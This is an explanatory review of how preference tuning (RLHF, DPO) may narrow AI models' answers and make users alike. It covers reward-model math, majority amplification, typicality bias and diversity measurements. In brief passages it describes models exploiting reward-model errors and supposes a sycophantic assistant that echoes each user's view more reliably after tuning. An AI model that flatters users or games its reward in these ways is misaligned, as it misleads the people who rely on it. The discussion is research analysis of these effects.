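# Does preference tuning make the opinions and writing of AI users more alike?

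## What preference tuning is and what it would mean for it to make people alike

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, have a person or another AI model judge which is better, and adjust the assistant to make answers like the better one more likely. This stage strongly influences an assistant's tone, layout and handling of contested questions. Some people worry that it also makes the assistant's answers more uniform, and that people who write and think with the assistant then become more alike. These assistants have a very large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for that company alone.

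The worry combines two claims, that preference tuning makes a model's answers more uniform and that using AI makes people more alike. Preference tuning could make the answers more uniform while users go on disagreeing as before, and using AI could make people more alike for reasons that have little to do with preference tuning, such as so many of them consulting the same few systems.

### How developers make an assistant

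A language model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of one) is to come next in a text, and it writes by drawing tokens one at a time according to those probabilities. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, replies with two sentences that give Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

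Preference tuning is meant to remove some variety from a model's answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. It is an open question how much other variety the tuning also removes.

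*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work adapts, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It could narrow a model's answers even without preference tuning, because it trains the model to write like a small group of people. A finished assistant has usually gone through both SFT and preference tuning, so comparing it with its base model cannot show which stage narrowed its answers.

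Next came the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which yields from 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. A standard way to connect such numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

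The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The higher-scored answer has a 73 percent chance if the gap is one point and an 88 percent chance if it is two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The contractors agreed with one another in about 73 percent of comparisons, and a single score per answer preserves little information about who disagreed or why.

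The last step of the recipe is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. This whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it maximizes

average of r(answer) − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability now to its probability at the start. An answer that has become twice as likely enters that average as log 2, or about 0.69. The weight β controls how far the model can move from its starting distribution to gain reward, with a larger β keeping it closer. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model optimized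 too hard against its scores ends up exploiting its errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves diversity and stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers, so people who design these methods have evidently expected narrowing for some time.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed as a simpler route to the same objective. For any reward function, the model that maximizes the expression above has a known form:

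tuned probability = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to a request add up to one. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned probability to the starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that request. This shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The result depends only on β and the probabilities that the two models assign to the two answers. Developers can therefore train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one relative to the starting model, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The weight β has the same role as before.

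Most current pipelines add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. All training after the base model is called post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail a pipeline of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The final stage has no KL penalty, an omission the report describes as common practice. For open-ended chat, which a program can't check, the reward in this stage is a quality score from another language model. Judgments of taste therefore still shape the model after the stage called preference tuning, so "after RLHF" or "after DPO" does not always mark the point where their influence ends.

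### Who does the judging

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collected what companies had disclosed about such groups. Roughly half of OpenAI's evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI had also selected evaluators partly for their agreement with the researchers' judgments, so the evaluators' tastes were more alike than their nationalities might suggest.

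Today an AI model makes many of the comparisons. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a judgment from a strong model at less than a cent. The Olmo 3 assistant for everyday chat learned from about 260,000 pairs, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes most of them. For 125,000 pairs, the developers took one answer from a large model and one from a much smaller model of the same family, and labelled the large model's answer as better without anyone judging the two. For another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of other models. The remaining 10,000 or so cover longer conversations and, according to *Olmo 3*, also pair a stronger model with a weaker one.

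The word "preference" is slightly misleading here, because the pairs encode a difference in capability or the taste of one judge. Findings about models trained on human raters in 2022 may not apply to models trained on these pairs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. If that is right, replacing human raters with a model could make assistants more alike, because the errors of many people partly cancel, while one model's bias recurs in every pair it labels and in every assistant trained on those labels.

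*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether AI judges simply favour predictable prose. In two families of small open models, SFT and DPO never raised a judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories by as much as one percentage point, though training did make the judges more responsive to a story's length and to the order of presentation. The models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the judges that large developers use, so the result makes a general preference for predictable prose less likely but doesn't rule it out.

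### From the model to its users

For preference tuning to make people alike, four things have to happen.

1. Tuning narrows the range of answers that a model gives.
2. People take up those answers in what they write, choose or believe.
3. The texts or opinions of different people become more alike as a result.
4. Those texts, and the ratings that users give, help to train later models, which start out narrower.

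Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others. To show that a training stage narrows a model's answers, researchers have to compare many answers to the same request from the same model before and after that stage. A single user never sees the narrowing. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short commentary on gwern.net, suggests that the loss of variety persists because each answer looks better by itself and the sameness is visible only across many answers.

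Uptake has to be measured in people, and the best evidence comes from experiments that randomly give some participants an assistant and others none. A model with a narrow range of answers may produce little uptake, because users bring their own drafts, facts and instructions, and different requests get different answers even from a model that always answers the same request the same way. Many users also read suggestions and ignore them.

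Measuring similarity between people requires comparing them with one another, which a study of how each person changed does not necessarily do. According to the same commentary, companies and researchers have trained other models on ChatGPT's output so widely that systems without any RLHF of their own pick up its manner. That would spread uniformity from one developer's models to another's, but it does not by itself show that each generation of models is less varied than the last.

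### Shift and homogenization

Suppose five people give their views on a ten-point scale, at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2. They then discuss the matter with an assistant. Three possible outcomes are these:

| | Positions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone moves up one point | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2 |
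| Everyone moves halfway towards 6 | 4, 5, 5.5, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Everyone moves halfway towards 5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1 |

Moving everyone up one point is a pure shift. The assistant has influenced all five people, but they disagree as much as before. Moving them halfway towards 6 produces a smaller shift and halves their differences, which is homogenization. Moving them halfway towards 5 also halves their differences but leaves the average unchanged, so a study that reported only averages would show no effect. An experiment showing that AI persuades people is therefore evidence of a shift. Whether it is also evidence of homogenization depends on how much the participants' opinions differed before and after, which the experimenters may not have published.

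The same toy case shows that users can become more alike without preference tuning being the cause. Suppose opinions in a large group have a standard deviation of 2, and each person moves halfway towards the assistant's answer. If the assistant gives everyone the same answer, the standard deviation falls to 1. If its answers vary as widely as the users' opinions but are unrelated to them, the standard deviation still falls to about 1.4, because averaging two independent opinions pulls extremes inward. So more than half of the drop would occur even if the model's answers had not narrowed at all. If the assistant were sycophantic and repeated each user's own view, the standard deviation would stay at 2, however narrow the model's answers to neutral questions were. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing people who use a tuned model with people who use the same model without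 that stage.

### How researchers measure variety

Opinions on a scale are easy to compare, but texts are harder because their wording and meaning can vary independently. "Ban cars from the city centre" and "private vehicles have no place downtown" express the same position without sharing a word. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its position but leaves nearly all its words unchanged. A model also chooses each word partly at random, so ten answers to one question will differ in wording even when the question effectively determines the idea they express.

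Counts of repeated phrases measure similarity in wording. Researchers split texts into short runs of words, such as three or four at a time, and calculate what share of the runs is unique or how many each text has in common with the others. The method is transparent, but longer texts repeat themselves more, and preference tuning tends to lengthen answers. *Olmo 3* reports that the preferred answer in a pair is often much longer than the other, and that models learn to write longer answers from such pairs unless developers filter them. If the share of unique phrases falls after tuning, this may be partly because the answers are longer.

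Sentence embeddings come closer to measuring meaning, because they catch paraphrases that phrase counts miss. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers compare two texts by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. They then average this over all pairs of texts. But the score mixes topic, tone and opinion, so an essay for a tax and an essay against it can score as very similar.

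For creative tasks, the idea is a more natural unit. Readers or a model group the answers that express the same idea, then count the groups. A hundred proposals for a new toy might contain sixty distinct ideas if people worked alone and twenty if they used an assistant. The count depends on how finely the sorters divide the answers, so it is informative only if they apply the same standard to both sets and do not know which set an answer came from.

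Survey answers measure opinion most directly, and their spread can be summarised by the standard deviation or the share of people choosing each option. However, the limits of the scale can make opinions look more alike than they are. If the five people above all became four points more favourable on a scale that stops at 10, they would answer 6, 8, 9, 10 and 10, because the last person could not answer 12. The standard deviation would fall from 2 to 1.5 even though their views were as far apart as before.

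Many experiments summarize their results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the example, the uniform move up one point gives a d of 0.5. The move halfway towards 6, which halved the disagreement, gives about 0.3, and the move halfway towards 5 gives zero. A d calculated on opinions measures shift, and d measures homogenization only when it is calculated on a score of similarity or variety, such as how closely each essay resembles the rest of its group.

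## Why preference tuning should narrow a model's answers

Preference tuning combines many people's judgments into one score per answer, then makes the model more likely to give the answers with the highest scores. In theory, a slightly higher score can make the model almost certain to give that answer, but at other settings its answers don't narrow at all. The result depends heavily on the KL weight β and on what the starting model already tended to write.

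### One score for a divided group of raters

A reward model receives a request and an answer, but no information about the person who judged the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. If 60 percent of raters always choose answer A over answer B and 40 percent always choose B, the pooled data look the same as if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose A 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model scores A about 0.4 points above B in both cases.

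Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two answers, the learned scores rank them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes that the data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

Imagine ten raters judging three replies to a question about city traffic: ban cars from the centre, charge them a fee, or build more parking. Six raters rank the ban first, the charge second and parking last. The other four rank the charge first, parking second and the ban last. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their comparisons, with the ban's score set to zero, gives these results:

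| Answer | Preferred to the ban | Preferred to the charge | Preferred to parking | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Charge | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Parking | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The charge gets the highest score, although six of the ten raters like the ban best and the ban would win a vote against either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Many people would call the result a sensible compromise in this case, but the winner depends partly on which other answers are in the pool. If the developers had left out parking, the ban would have scored highest, by 0.4 points.

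Comparisons also record which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to 80 percent of users and ten points more useful to the other 20 percent. Average usefulness rises by 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it.

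The same paper proves that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons of this kind. It doesn't treat this purely as a defect, because a rule that counted how strongly people feel would give more influence to those with the most extreme preferences. The learned ranking does match average usefulness when raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer.

They also tested pooling on real data. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the more harmless. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52 percent of cases, and one trained on the harmlessness comparisons did so in 4 percent. Training on both sets gave 25 percent,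 a standard that neither group of raters had applied.

A single score loses information about disagreement, but the narrowing comes from optimizing a model against the scores. Without that step, a model that gave each reply about traffic in proportion to exp(score) would recommend the charge 51 percent of the time, the ban 38 percent and parking 11 percent.

### How optimization enlarges a majority

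Under a KL penalty, the best possible tuned model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r / β) and rescales. For two answers the rescaling cancels, which leaves

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

In the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers A, the gap r(A) − r(B) equals log(p / (1 − p)). Substituting this gives

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

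*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this result to argue that RLHF and DPO overrepresent majorities. Suppose a starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters prefer A by 60 to 40, which is odds of 1.5. At β = 1, the tuned model also gives A 60 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the model gives A 98 percent of the time. According to the paper, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

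| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The same calculation applies to the replies about traffic, where at β = 0.1 the charge's lead of 0.31 points gives it about 95 percent of the answers. The ban gets less than 5 percent, though six in ten raters prefer it. Slocum and colleagues consider a survey in which 55 percent of people choose a higher minimum wage as the best way to reduce income inequality, and 20, 15 and 10 percent choose three other policies. If the scores reflected those shares and the starting model were equally likely to give each answer, more than 99.9 percent of its answers after tuning at β = 0.1 would favour a higher minimum wage.

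Whether that is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If 80 percent of them pick the correct answer to a factual question and 20 percent make a mistake, a model that is right nearly every time is better than one that reproduces their error rate. Slocum and colleagues accept this point, and suggest that noise in the data may be one reason their own models got worse at full proportional representation. Some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors must also have come from carelessness. The formula doesn't distinguish a careless minority from one with different values, so a β that removes the errors also removes disagreement over values.

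Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The second account fits the algebra better. Without a penalty, a model would always give the majority's preferred answer, even if preferences were split 51 to 49. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to show that some such term is necessary. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone unavoidably collapses a language model's distribution.

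Slocum and colleagues nevertheless have a reason for their diagnosis. The KL penalty combines a reward for variety with a penalty for text the starting model was unlikely to produce, and a single coefficient, β, sets the weight of both. Developers who raise β to protect variety therefore also keep the model closer to its original behavior. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two parts separate weights.

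The penalty prevents complete collapse, but it can still leave an answer with almost no probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the starting model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimum. In the 80 to 20 case at β = 0.1, however, the minority's answer has a probability of only about one in a million.

### What the starting model contributes

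So far the starting model has been even between the two answers, which real models seldom are. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the optimum in a form that separates the two influences:

log(odds after tuning) = log(odds before tuning) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but the starting model gives A only 10 percent of the time. At β = 1, the tuned model gives A about 14 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the raters' preference outweighs the starting bias, and the model gives A 86.5 percent of the time. A β of about 0.16 would match the raters' 60 percent, but a pair with a different starting bias would need a different β, and developers use one value for the whole run.

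Xiao and colleagues make this inherited bias their main objection to standard RLHF. It persists even with a perfect reward model, and even if KL is replaced with another measure of distance from the same family. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model virtually disregards minority preferences. If the starting model almost never gives A, the tuned model may almost never give it either, whatever the raters prefer.

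Xiao and colleagues tested how common such lopsided starting points are by generating two answers to each of many prompts with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the answers' probabilities. Very often, one answer had nearly all of their combined probability. The reward models' preferences between the two answers were much more even.

This evidence that opinions are vanishing is weaker than it looks. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance. Two texts can also express the same opinion but differ enormously in probability. To show that a starting model suppresses a view, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways of expressing it.

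GX-Chen and colleagues argue from the formula that "mode collapse", the concentration of a model's answers on one or a few outputs, can result from successful training, though people often describe it as a failure. At common settings, they argue, the optimum itself has a single peak, so perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would still lead there. If they are right, a better optimizer would make the problem worse by bringing the model closer to that peak. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better of two answers becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Small simulations with known rewards behaved as the formula predicts, concentrating on the best-scoring answer when β was low and spreading over more answers, including bad ones, when it was high.

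### Ties and the taste for familiar text

Open-ended requests often have many answers of about equal merit. If two answers have exactly the same score, the second term in the formula is zero at every β, and the tuned model keeps the starting model's ratio between them. GX-Chen and colleagues stress the drawback for mathematics, where every correct solution earns the same reward, so an unusual one never becomes more likely relative to a common one. The result is reassuring about narrowing, since tuning to the optimum preserves the balance among equally good answers.

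Slocum and colleagues claim more than their formula supports here. They argue that if people have no strong preference between two synonyms, RLHF would settle on one of them nearly all the time. The formula gives that result only for a near tie and a very small β. An exact tie would leave both words in use, and a 51 to 49 split becomes 98 to 2 at β = 0.01 but only 60 to 40 at β = 0.1.

However, near ties are probably the normal case, because a reward model trained on limited data will rarely give two answers identical scores. An accidental gap of 0.1 points would turn an even split into 73 to 27 at β = 0.1 and into about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. Tuning could remove some variety this way even if nobody preferred the answer that survived.

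Raters may also break ties in a consistent direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and find fluent statements more believable. As a measure of how typical a text is, they use the probability that a base model gives it:

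score = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

The weight α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum, with the base model as the starting point, gives

tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters, and an exponent above one favours whatever was already common. Take three equally good jokes that the starting model tells 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. An exponent of 2 changes the shares to 78, 20 and 2 percent. An exponent of 6.7 gives the most common joke 99 percent.

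To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5. Each increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being judged more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. As relative typicality rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the chance of being judged more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

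The exponent implied by this estimate depends on the answer's length, because the researchers estimated α on the average log-probability per token, while the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer, whose logarithm is a sum over all its tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, α = 0.57 implies an exponent of about 1.06 at β = 0.1, or 1.57 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, only a single-token answer would have an exponent of 6.7, and HelpSteer's ratings can't show whether the bias is as strong for answers that short. Still, the arithmetic suggests that typicality bias should narrow names and one-line replies more than essays.

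Part of the estimate α may also reflect a reasonable preference for better writing, rather than a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and organization, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the better written one. The tuned model would still move towards typical text, but "bias" would be a less apt word for this.

It is also unclear how much a human bias matters now that AI models make so many of the comparisons, because they may not share it. Training gave the small AI judges that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested almost no preference for predictable prose.

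### Where real training departs from the formula

All of these formulas describe an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Developers can preserve more of a model's variety by ending a run early, and Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI has done so. They object that early stopping only reduces the distortion, because the training target is itself biased. The last stage of a pipeline such as Olmo 3's has no KL penalty, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. The optimum then puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, so the model keeps its variety only because training is limited or the scores are nearly tied.

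Values of β are also hard to compare between projects, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. The calculation that turns 60 percent into 98 percent assumes scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of 0.4 means a 60 to 40 split. In RLHF, developers may rescale the reward model's output before optimizing against it. If they do, a published β of 0.1 is of little use by itself for predicting how much a majority will grow.

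The picture of a divided population fits some modern preference data poorly. Most of the pairs used to train the Olmo 3 chat assistant reflect a gap in model size or the verdict of one AI judge, so they contain no human minority whose preferences training could suppress. Training still favors high-scoring answers, but this moves the assistant towards one model's habits instead of a majority's opinion. We cannot tell from the algebra whether this narrows the answers more or less than human ratings would.

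Voting theory also assumes a short list of fixed candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that a language model chooses from a vast space of possible texts and that the model itself changes while developers collect data. Some of those texts describe several positions. An assistant asked about income inequality could explain all four policies and the case for each, and raters on every side might prefer that answer to one that argued for their opponents' choice. Tuning would then make the model give much the same balanced survey every time. Its answers would have narrowed by the usual measures, but each reader would see more views than if the model had argued for one policy chosen at random.

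Some finished assistants' answers look more varied than the calculations suggest. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to the same prompts. They measured how alike two independent answers to one prompt tend to be, then divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. On survey questions, three of the four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than the human programmers did.

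Those figures compare finished models with people, not with the same models before tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of preference tuning. They do show that an assistant's answers need not be narrow. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that SFT has no built-in tendency towards too little variety. A model trained on limited data can show more or less variety than people do, and it approaches the human level as it learns the human distribution more accurately. With preference tuning, more data would only locate the same lopsided optimum more precisely.

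### Why narrower answers need not make users alike

Everything above concerns repeated answers to one request, but different users rarely send the same request. How often they receive the same answer depends on the variety of their requests as well as the variety of the model's answers. Suppose a completely narrow model has one answer for each request, and users choose among 100 equally common requests with 100 different answers. Two random users then receive the same answer 1 percent of the time. If users instead all send the same request to a more varied model with ten equally likely answers, two of them receive the same answer 10 percent of the time.

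Preference tuning can also make answers to different requests more alike. One reward model scores the answers to every request, so if it gives higher scores to a certain layout or a cautious tone, that bias can affect millions of conversations on unrelated subjects. A test that repeats a single prompt would miss this kind of similarity. The shared style could make people's writing more uniform even if their subjects and opinions remained as varied.

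Preference tuning could instead help preserve users' differences of opinion, because an answer's score depends on the request, and a request often reveals what the user thinks. If raters prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the highest-scoring answer for a supporter of a car ban differs from the highest-scoring answer for an opponent. The amplification that turns a 60 percent preference into a 98 percent one would then make the assistant agree more reliably with each of them.

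## Measurements of models before and after each training stage

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the intermediate versions of their assistants, so researchers comparing models before and after a training stage have to use open models, most of them small. Preference tuning often makes these models' outputs less varied, but in the best-documented case, supervised fine-tuning had already removed more of the variety than preference tuning did.

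### Summaries trained on human judgments

For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarize Reddit posts. They first applied SFT, using about 120,000 posts with summaries written by the posters. They then applied RLHF, using about 64,000 comparisons by human contractors and a β of 0.05. The SFT and RLHF models each wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 posts.

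The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, as measured by counts of distinct phrases and by sentence embeddings. The two models hardly differed on a third measure, which used a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

Kirk and colleagues then compared summaries of different posts, which can reveal a shared style. The RLHF model's summaries were again more alike than the SFT model's, though by a much smaller margin. The reward model's scoring can't fully explain this, because when the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 16 SFT summaries for each post, the selected summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT output. The reinforcement learning itself therefore seems to have contributed.

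According to the formula for the optimum, raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, should keep the tuned model closer to the more varied SFT model. But in their test, raising it made the summaries both worse and less varied. The trend must eventually reverse, because a large enough β would leave the SFT model unchanged, but developers can't assume that a somewhat heavier penalty will preserve variety.

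These results cover a narrow task. For models trained to follow general instructions, which are closer to a chat assistant, initial tests showed no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked badly on longer answers. They also started their comparison at the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), another early study, found that SFT and reward-based tuning have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its finished answers.

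### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One is the base model. Three come from successive stages of training Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three from stages of training Instruct, which answers directly. The developers made the other six, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

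Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues removed Think's reasoning and compared only the final answers. They measured variety mainly as one minus the average cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

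| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both of the lines that used them. The Instruct row doesn't show that its developers started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. By that point, variety had fallen to 38 percent of the base model's level. A second round of SFT on different data raised it to 62 percent, and DPO then cut it to 39 percent. So DPO removed more than a third of the variety Instruct had left after SFT, but only about a tenth of Think's.

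Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early collapse in Think to its SFT data. About 2.3 million examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained to imitate two similar models will write in a narrow range. The 2.2 million examples for Instruct came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which may be why variety partly recovered. This explanation is plausible, but nobody varied only the number of source models. The two datasets also differ in format and tasks, and further training might restore some variety to a collapsed model whatever the data.

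This would also help reconcile the two studies. Kirk and colleagues' SFT data came from many Reddit users, so their SFT model probably still had plenty of variety for RLHF to remove. Think had lost most of its variety before DPO began. The loss measured at any stage depends on how much variety earlier stages left, so a small loss at DPO doesn't show that DPO would remove little variety from a more varied model.

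A stage-by-stage comparison can also attribute the loss to the wrong cause. The teacher models were already fully trained assistants. If preference tuning had narrowed them, Olmo 3 would have inherited that narrowness through its SFT data, and the comparison would count it as a loss from SFT.

Olmo 3's preference pairs were largely synthetic or judged by AI, so the DPO figures show the effect of one kind of current preference tuning, not the effect of human taste. Kirk and colleagues' figures remain the better evidence on human raters.

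The RL-Zero models kept an average of 93 percent of the base model's variety, but they gained little quality. They solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 93 percent for Think, and an AI judge rated their stories no higher than the base model's. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half of the base model's variety, far more than the average loss. Most of their rewards came from automatic checks, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning from human preferences. They do confirm that real training can stop far short of the theoretical optimum.

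The averages for the other lines also conceal differences between tasks. These are the raw scores for four of them, where a lower number means more similar answers:

| Task | Base | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO | Final Instruct | Final Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.091 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.199 |
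| Contested and value-laden questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.051 |

DPO removed far more of the Instruct model's variety on news summaries than SFT had. SFT removed most of the variety on stories and contested questions, while answers to GSM8K became more varied after DPO. The final Think and Instruct models had similar levels of variety on stories and contested questions, although they had lost it at different stages.

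### More varied words, fewer different answers

Counting repeated phrases would not have revealed most of this narrowing. On story prompts, Think used a wider range of phrases than the base model but told more similar stories. Karouzos and colleagues' length-adjusted score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in distinct phrases may come from the base model repeating itself. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison even, though the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, and a lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely words more often.

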